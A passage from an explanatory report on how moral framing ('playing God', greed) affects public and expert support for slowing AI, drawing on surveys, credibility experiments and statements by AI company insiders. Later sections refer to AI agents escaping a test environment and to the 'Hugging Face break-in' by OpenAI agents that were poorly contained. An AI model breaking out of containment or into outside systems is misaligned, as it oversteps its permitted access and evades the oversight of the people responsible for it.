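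Religious people may also see more promise in AI. According to Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 19% of practising Christians see AI as both a high opportunity and a high risk, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. People who see both might prefer careful development to a complete stop.

The closest evidence on policy is about AI systems that could have experiences of their own, such as feelings. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), more religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating such systems now and of banning them. People further to the political right were less supportive of regulating them now.

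In the survey, religion and right-wing politics were associated with opposite views on this issue, even though speakers often treat religious people and conservatives as one audience. A playing-God message might therefore appeal to the faith of conservative churchgoers while the policy it supports puts them off. The survey measured existing views, so it doesn't show whether a message would have either effect.

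In the same study, more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage the development of AI systems that have experiences. Religion doesn't lead everyone to the same view of AI, and some researchers' faith may be compatible with building these systems.

### Results from other countries

Party and personal characteristics mattered less in Germany than these American results might suggest. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people and estimated that 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements for AI. Age, sex and income each explained less than 1% of the variation in support.

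People's opinion of the European Union's proposed AI law better predicted their support for legal requirements. Support was 93% among those who thought the law was not strict enough and still 73% among those who thought it was too strict. Because support was so high overall, there was little variation to explain. A question about slowing AI might have divided Germans more.

In a study of Germans, support for legal requirements for AI depended partly on voting intention among people who saw AI as a risk, but had no direct link to it in the statistical model among those who saw AI as an opportunity. If the same is true elsewhere, a warning could make people more worried about AI and also make the issue more partisan. However, the study compared different people at one time, so it did not test what happens when someone starts to worry.

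There is less evidence on religion outside the United States. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a study of Polish university students in which those with strong religious beliefs appeared more susceptible to fear of AI.

### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to values its usual opponents hold. It draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement rests on a few basic concerns. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity.

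An environmental campaigner who usually talks about harm to vulnerable people might therefore talk to conservatives about cleansing a polluted country. In a 2013 study by Feinberg and Willer, messages about purity made conservatives' environmental attitudes about as favourable as liberals'. The approach later worked in conversations about abortion tailored to each person's values, and in videos about wearing masks, which changed conservatives' beliefs for at least a week. In the example closest to an accusation, people supported a political candidate less after reading criticism based on their own values.

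Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe the record of reframing as generally positive, but list several studies in which it failed or worked only partly. In one, from 2014, reframing worked with appeals to conservative values but not liberal ones. Another, by Luttrell and Trentadue in 2024, contrasts with the success of the mask videos. Feinberg and Willer suggest that some messages failed because they didn't stir the right moral emotions or sound right to their audience. They may be right, but this explanation could be applied to any failure unless researchers check for those qualities before measuring persuasion.

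In their last two studies, Castelo and Ward tested whether moral reframing would make conservatives more accepting of AI. In study 4, participants read one of two arguments for using AI in health care. The fairness argument was that AI would give people more equal access to good care, and the purity argument was that it would reduce the number of diseased and infected people.

| Audience | Average support after fairness argument | Average support after purity argument |
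|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 6.51 | 6.76 |
| Liberals | 7.90 | 7.07 |

The difference among conservatives could easily be due to chance, but the comparison included only 54 of them and could have missed a medium-sized effect. The result for the 250 liberals is much clearer. The purity argument left them less supportive than the fairness argument did (d ≈ 0.46).

For study 5, Castelo and Ward recruited only conservatives and strengthened the conservative text by adding that technological innovation is the American way and that keeping Americans healthy is a patriotic duty. Among the 188 people in the analysis, average support was 6.23 after this text and 6.26 after one about fairness and care. The margin of error on Cohen's d is about 0.3, so the result rules out a large advantage for the conservative text but not a small one.

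Neither study included a group that read no argument, so both texts may have persuaded conservatives equally well, or neither may have persuaded them at all. The crime-surveillance experiment, which had a control group and used arguments against the technology, also found no sign that people respond best to messages that match their own moral concerns. The evidence for moral reframing is therefore weaker on AI than on the environment, though none of these AI studies was about slowing AI development.

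### Playing God for conservatives, greed for liberals

Researchers have not tested whether playing-God or greed messages change support for slowing AI by different amounts among liberals and conservatives. Moral foundations theory suggests that a playing-God message should suit conservatives because it appeals to authority and perhaps purity, while a greed message about companies that endanger others for profit should suit liberals because it appeals to care and fairness. This reasoning assumes that liberals and conservatives emphasise different values, which researchers have tested.

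Existing opinions offer some support for the idea that arguments about greed appeal more to the left. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to say that companies should not make unlimited profits from AI, and in Britain, Green voters were much keener than Conservatives to rein in billionaires. But these differences in existing opinion don't show whom a message about greed would persuade. It could have more effect on a Republican who hasn't thought much about AI companies than on a Democrat who already agrees with it.

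A speaker can also base a charge of greed on conservative values. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, says AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite. Saying that companies are betraying their country's workers appeals to loyalty as well as fairness, as the British message about workers did.

The evidence is weaker that the playing-God argument appeals especially to religious conservatives. Waytz and Young found that religiosity does not explain the objection to playing God, so the objection is not confined to that group. Conservatives were more supportive of banning advanced AI in 2023, which fits the expectation, but perceived danger accounted for most of the difference. A message about technical accidents could appeal to that concern without mentioning God.

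Who makes an argument may matter as much as what it says. Castelo and Ward suggest that reframed arguments might work better coming from a trusted conservative than from university researchers in an online survey. By the same logic, a pastor might make the playing-God argument more convincingly than a secular campaigner.

Some campaigners may not want to make the "playing God" argument. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose an environmental message for a conservative audience, and 73% chose the one based on conservative values, mainly because they expected it to work. But participants overall felt that the message based on liberal values was truer to themselves. An atheist who accuses AI developers of taking God's role would have more reason to feel insincere, and listeners might notice.

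Tailoring a message to one group is also difficult in public, because the other group hears it too. If the result for liberals in study 4 also held for warnings about AI, a message based on purity could lose support among liberals without gaining any among conservatives. This is uncertain, because an argument about infected people is very different from one about humans taking God's role.

Neither message addresses the objection that a slowdown would help China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, prioritized keeping the lead. Someone who accepts the danger but fears losing to China may agree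 that American developers are arrogant or greedy and still want them to win.

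## What moral accusations cost with experts

A message that wins over voters can alienate AI experts. Campaigners need those experts to testify, explain how systems fail and help write workable rules, so a small gain in public support may not justify losing much of their goodwill.

A moral accusation could lead experts to judge the speaker less accurate, or to refuse to work with the speaker even on policies they both support. If the speaker is a scientist, it could also reduce the public's trust in them. Researchers have measured this loss of public trust many times, though mostly with climate scientists who recommend a policy, not AI researchers who accuse a company. A small pilot study asked AI researchers what they thought of different warnings, but none of the warnings was chosen to test an accusation. Lost cooperation is harder to measure in an experiment, but people on both sides of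 disputes about AI risk have described it.

### Public trust in scientists who take a side

Scientists who recommend policies usually keep their credibility. *The Science of Science Advocacy*, in The Scientist, describes an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues with 1,235 Americans. Most participants did not rate a fictitious climate scientist as less credible after the scientist argued for a specific policy.

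A scientist's credibility can depend more on what they recommend than on whether they recommend anything. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) had 2,453 American adults read part of a newspaper opinion piece by an invented "Dr. Wilson". One version described only a danger, such as flu. Another added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand washing, and a third added a contentious one, such as compulsory flu shots. The table shows how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with the version without one. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

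| Topic | Mild proposal | Contentious proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22* | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05* | +0.17* |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01* |

The only clear loss was for compulsory flu shots, with a d of about 0.27. The many Americans who already think AI is moving too fast might see a pause in AI development as mild, while those who fear falling behind China might see it as contentious.

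Telling people what to do may have little effect on trust by itself. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a study of face masks. Half saw only the findings, and half also saw the study's recommendation that everyone start wearing masks. The recommendation had no detectable effect on trust overall, in a trial large enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.14. Liberals seemed to trust the post's author more when the post included the recommendation, and conservatives less, but this was one of five such comparisons and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

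A Dutch study found a similar hint of polarisation. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 Dutch adults a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. He seemed slightly more credible when he urged readers to remove their tiles than when he only gave the facts (d of about 0.18, estimated from the published p-value). But readers who worried little about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower. The professor also said that he had removed his own tiles, which may have helped him more than the advocacy. Removing tiles is also uncontroversial, and van Sebille and colleagues point out that the scientist in Kotcher's experiment did lose credibility when he supported something more controversial, nuclear energy.

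Activism damages experts' credibility more than giving advice does. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate two environmental scientists, one of whom was an activist. In the first study, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated this scientist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than the other, but just as persuasive. In the second, with 636 people, the activist organised protests outside companies' offices and was arrested for blocking a railway. Participants again rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the scientist's whole field less.

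The negative effects were small. Thürmer and colleagues planned the second study around the effect size they had found in the first, d = 0.15. Even an effect this small may be partly due to how the non-activist scientist was described. The one in the first study claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", and the one in the second openly answered questions and gave evidence-based information. Each participant also read about both scientists, which made the contrast easy to notice.

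Of these scientists, the protester most resembles someone who accuses AI companies of greed, because protesting outside a company's office implies that the company is doing wrong. But participants read about an arrest rather than an accusation, and many people disapprove of blocking railways whatever the cause. A scientist who calmly tells a newspaper that a company is reckless might lose less.

Many of the people who warn about AI are AI researchers themselves. If an accusation leads the public to distrust AI researchers in general, people may discount the researchers' warnings as well as the companies' reassurances.

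Scientists can also lose credibility by appearing partisan. University of Bath's *Risks of Academics' Political Engagement on Social Media* describes an experiment in which 1,700 Americans rated fictional scientists by their profiles and posts, and found the politically neutral ones most credible. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans said scientists should take an active role in policy debates. An attack on technology billionaires may sound partisan to some listeners even if the speaker belongs to no party.

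Expressing strong emotion seems less risky than blaming others. *Narratives of hope and concern?* (2025) found that climate scientists could express optimism or pessimism without necessarily losing credibility, though credibility improved only when the story a scientist told matched the emotion. An AI researcher who is frightened may therefore be able to say so.

### Why an accuser's own motives matter

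Accusing someone of greed invites listeners to question the speaker's own motives. In Beall and colleagues' experiment, how a proposal affected Wilson's credibility depended partly on why people thought he had written the piece, especially whether he seemed to want to serve the public or to persuade it. This is only a correlation, but a researcher who works for a rival company or sells a book about AI risk might well face more suspicion than one with nothing to gain.

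*Values in environmental research* (2017) found in two experiments that scientists who acknowledged their values could lose credibility, depending partly on whether the audience shared those values. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (2024) found that seeming competent was important in every field, while the link between seeming moral and being trusted was stronger in fields that people argue about. A moral stand might therefore raise or lower trust in a scientist, depending on whether listeners admire it or find it unfair.

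Keeping facts and judgements apart may limit the loss. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Bienzeisler and Post compared scientists who claimed that research proves a policy right with scientists who offered a policy as an option and admitted the limits of their expertise. The second approach made trust less politically polarised, mainly by raising it among the people whose politics the advice challenged most. Likewise, if an AI researcher reports that an agent escaped its test environment and separately says that continuing such tests is wrong, a listener who rejects the judgement could still believe the report.

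### How AI experts differ from the public

Experts like AI more than the public does, but that doesn't mean they oppose regulation. In spring 2021, before ChatGPT, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023). The table shows how much higher the students' average answers were than the public's on five-point scales.

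| Statement | Students compared with the public |
|---|---|
| AI should be used | +1.17 |
| AI will benefit me | +1.04 |
| AI will benefit society | +0.82 |
| AI should be carefully managed | +0.28 |
| The government should regulate AI | No clear difference (0.02) |

A speaker who condemned the technology itself, as in the playing-God frame, would therefore have risked losing more of this group's support than one who asked for rules.

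The greed frame might also have met more resistance among the students. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured "techno-skepticism" with four statements, including that new technologies are "more about making profits rather than making peoples' lives better" and that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable. The students scored about half a standard deviation lower than the public. But the score averaged all four statements, which concerned technology in general.

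Most of the students had jobs in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI. They were also younger, richer and much more likely to be male than the public, which may explain part of the difference. Their answers are a better guide to software engineers in 2021 than to the people building advanced AI now.

AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. For their Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares borrowed a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered it, the median estimate was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The average is so far above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

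This disagreement makes it hard to tell how much standing a speaker loses with experts by making a moral accusation. A researcher who puts the risk near zero will think that anyone who accuses companies of gambling with human lives is wrong about the facts, however politely they say it. The speaker then loses standing because of the claim about danger, and a message that warned of extinction from a technical accident would have the same problem.

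More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and most of the researchers came from universities or leading AI companies. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The worry is that AI systems could design better AI systems, which would design better ones still. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth.

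The researchers disagreed about whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them. Almost all favoured making companies more transparent. Their most frequent concerns included the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the most capable systems for their own use. These concerns overlap with the greed frame, though someone can worry about concentrated power without thinking anyone is greedy.

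Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They found some participants through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. The interviews are useful for learning how such researchers reason, but 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of what the whole field believes.

### What AI researchers think of warnings

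For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), Gates and Burns showed 28 researchers introductory texts and talks about AI safety. They chose the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each item, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material written by and for people in their field. Some disliked philosophical arguments, a focus on existential risk or an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence and less speculation.

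These preferences suggest that researchers would respond badly to a speaker who accuses developers of hubris in sweeping terms. But Gates and Burns did not compare versions of the same text with different tones. The most popular item, a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, says little about AI risk, so readers may have liked it because it gave them less to disagree with. Liking a text also doesn't mean being persuaded by it, and the same caveat applies to the MaxDiff rankings of campaign messages. With 28 participants, the study could detect only large differences.

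Researchers do seem willing to listen to arguments about catastrophe in conversation. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* reports on Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and the risks of advanced systems. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The study had no comparison group, and people may credit an interview with a change that had other causes. Still, unlike a slogan, a long conversation lets an expert object and get an answer.

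### When experts attack each other's motives

Some of the best-documented accusations in this field are those AI researchers have made against each other. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) catalogue the disputes between people focused on present harms, such as discrimination, and people focused on AI that humans cannot control. They call the two camps Ethics and Alignment, but stress that these are stereotypes.

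Critics on the Ethics side have called the Alignment camp elitist and accused it of neglecting harms to minorities, and some have traced its ideas to eugenics. Alignment researchers complain that these critics use insults such as "fearmongering" instead of arguments, and that people who raise concerns in good faith have suffered for it socially and professionally. Ethics researchers likewise say that others dismiss their concerns as "pet issues", and that some of them have suffered at work for raising those concerns.

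According to Bristow and colleagues, the conflict affects how far people who work on AI can trust each other and collaborate. Cooperation suffers even though both camps support many of the same policies and think that technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously. For example, researchers concerned with present harms criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause because it dwelt on speculative risks.

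The conflict can't show how much damage the accusations did, because the camps also disagree about money, priorities and whether uncontrollable AI is likely at all. They might have cooperated just as little without the accusations. But the pattern fits the finding that people were slightly less willing to compromise after moral messages about hiring algorithms. It also suggests that accusing a company may alienate these experts less than accusing fellow researchers, since both camps already distrust the companies.

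Fear of losing colleagues' respect may also keep experts quiet. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that taking a public position will reduce public trust in science from the worry that it will make other scientists doubt one's ability to produce objective knowledge. Most of the experiments on credibility address only the first worry. An AI researcher might privately agree that a company is reckless but avoid appearing beside someone who says so, and an opinion survey would not detect this reluctance.

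### Flattery, distraction and moral panic

Some experts object that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that saying a technology could destroy civilisation serves as proof of its power, and so of its market value. The warnings can also justify strict licensing, which large companies can afford and small rivals can't. Meanwhile, the public gives less attention to strained power grids, pollution, exploited workers and the use of people's data.

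Luccioni and LaCroix call the reaction to AI a moral panic, a sociological term for public outrage that far exceeds the actual harm. In a typical panic, authorities turn people against a marginal group, such as drug users. Luccioni and LaCroix say that in this one the industry's own leaders spread the alarm, and the target is an imaginary, all-powerful "AI" instead of the people who profit from particular products.

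Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines gave little support to the claim about distraction, at least among ordinary readers. The claim that warnings serve the companies is harder to test. Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. If that's right, a leading company doesn't want at least some of the rules prompted by fear of AI, though it might welcome others that hurt its rivals more.

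Calling outrage over AI a "moral panic" also assumes that the danger is too small to justify it, which is the question in dispute. Someone who accepts even the median researcher's 5% estimate would not think a strong reaction excessive. The warnings also don't come only from people with AI to sell, since Field and colleagues' interviews included university researchers.

Luccioni and LaCroix's objection to talk of catastrophe applies more to the technical-accident frame than to the greed frame. They complain that accounts of the Hugging Face break-in treated OpenAI's security failures as the unpredictable quirks of a "rogue" AI rather than as an ordinary failure of corporate responsibility. They want critics to name the decisions and the companies behind them. A speaker who avoids blame to sound scientific could lose these experts' support, while a specific accusation against OpenAI might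 win their agreement.

### Conduct and character

Another objection is that accusations of greed misdescribe the people who build AI. A start-up founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought many researchers were mainly concerned with superintelligence, while their companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. If so, accusations of greed may fit the pressure on the companies fairly well but misdescribe many of their researchers.

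A moral argument can be made without any claim about motives. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that AI companies have a stronger duty to hold back than the driver, because they are risking billions of lives, nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds, and they have asked almost none of the people at risk. The argument doesn't depend on whether the driver is greedy, vain or merely impatient.

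The case for halting AI development depends on the size of the risk. Häggström discusses a threshold proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would not support a halt if the risk of extinction were below 2%. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was higher, though it also covered outcomes short of extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a threshold to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe would pass 50% at the 35th. Experts can check this reasoning and dispute its numbers, which is harder with a claim that someone is arrogant.

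He also concedes that if every person could veto a project that might harm them, almost no large project could go ahead. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

### Insiders who accuse the companies

By September 2026, some people inside the companies were using moral language too. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "gambling with our lives".

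Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly endorsed the warning from his colleague, who had accused the company of irresponsibility. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But he also defended the company's intentions, writing that he believed it was "trying its best".

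Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing forward at all costs absurd. He thought no company had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to responsibly keep expanding its systems at full speed for much longer. He was criticizing a race that includes his own company, and he did not accuse anyone of greed or arrogance.

These statements weaken the objection that only outsiders who misunderstand AI use moral language about it. They don't show how most of the speakers' colleagues reacted, and people who speak out may be unusual. An insider also risks seeming hypocritical. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research in which climate scientists lost credibility when people learned they had large carbon footprints. Coxon avoided that problem by resigning, but someone who condemns the race and stays may have to explain why. Bores made a related charge, that the technology industry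 has a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

Someone can also accuse the companies of recklessness without believing in superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that nobody knows how to build it and that OpenAI and Anthropic are many innovations away from it. He still calls the experiments behind the Hugging Face break-in reckless and negligent. He says OpenAI gave its agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and failed to contain them properly, and he compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one would finish the course.

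Newport's explanation is closer to hubris than to greed. He allows that OpenAI may have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public, but thinks the main cause is a belief that humanity's fate depends on winning the race to superintelligence. He argues that people who believe this care less about the damage they do. He wants outsiders to intervene, and says that slowing these two companies would leave most other kinds of AI research untouched.

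His forecast may well be wrong. In the same month, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. But the charge of negligence depends on what OpenAI did during a test, so experts can accept it just as easily whether they expect superintelligence soon or think it impossible. Newport also writes that the people at these companies are "far too weird" to act reasonably. Hubinger and Pachocki also want more caution, and they would probably find it easier to work with someone who called the tests negligent than with someone who called the two of them weird.
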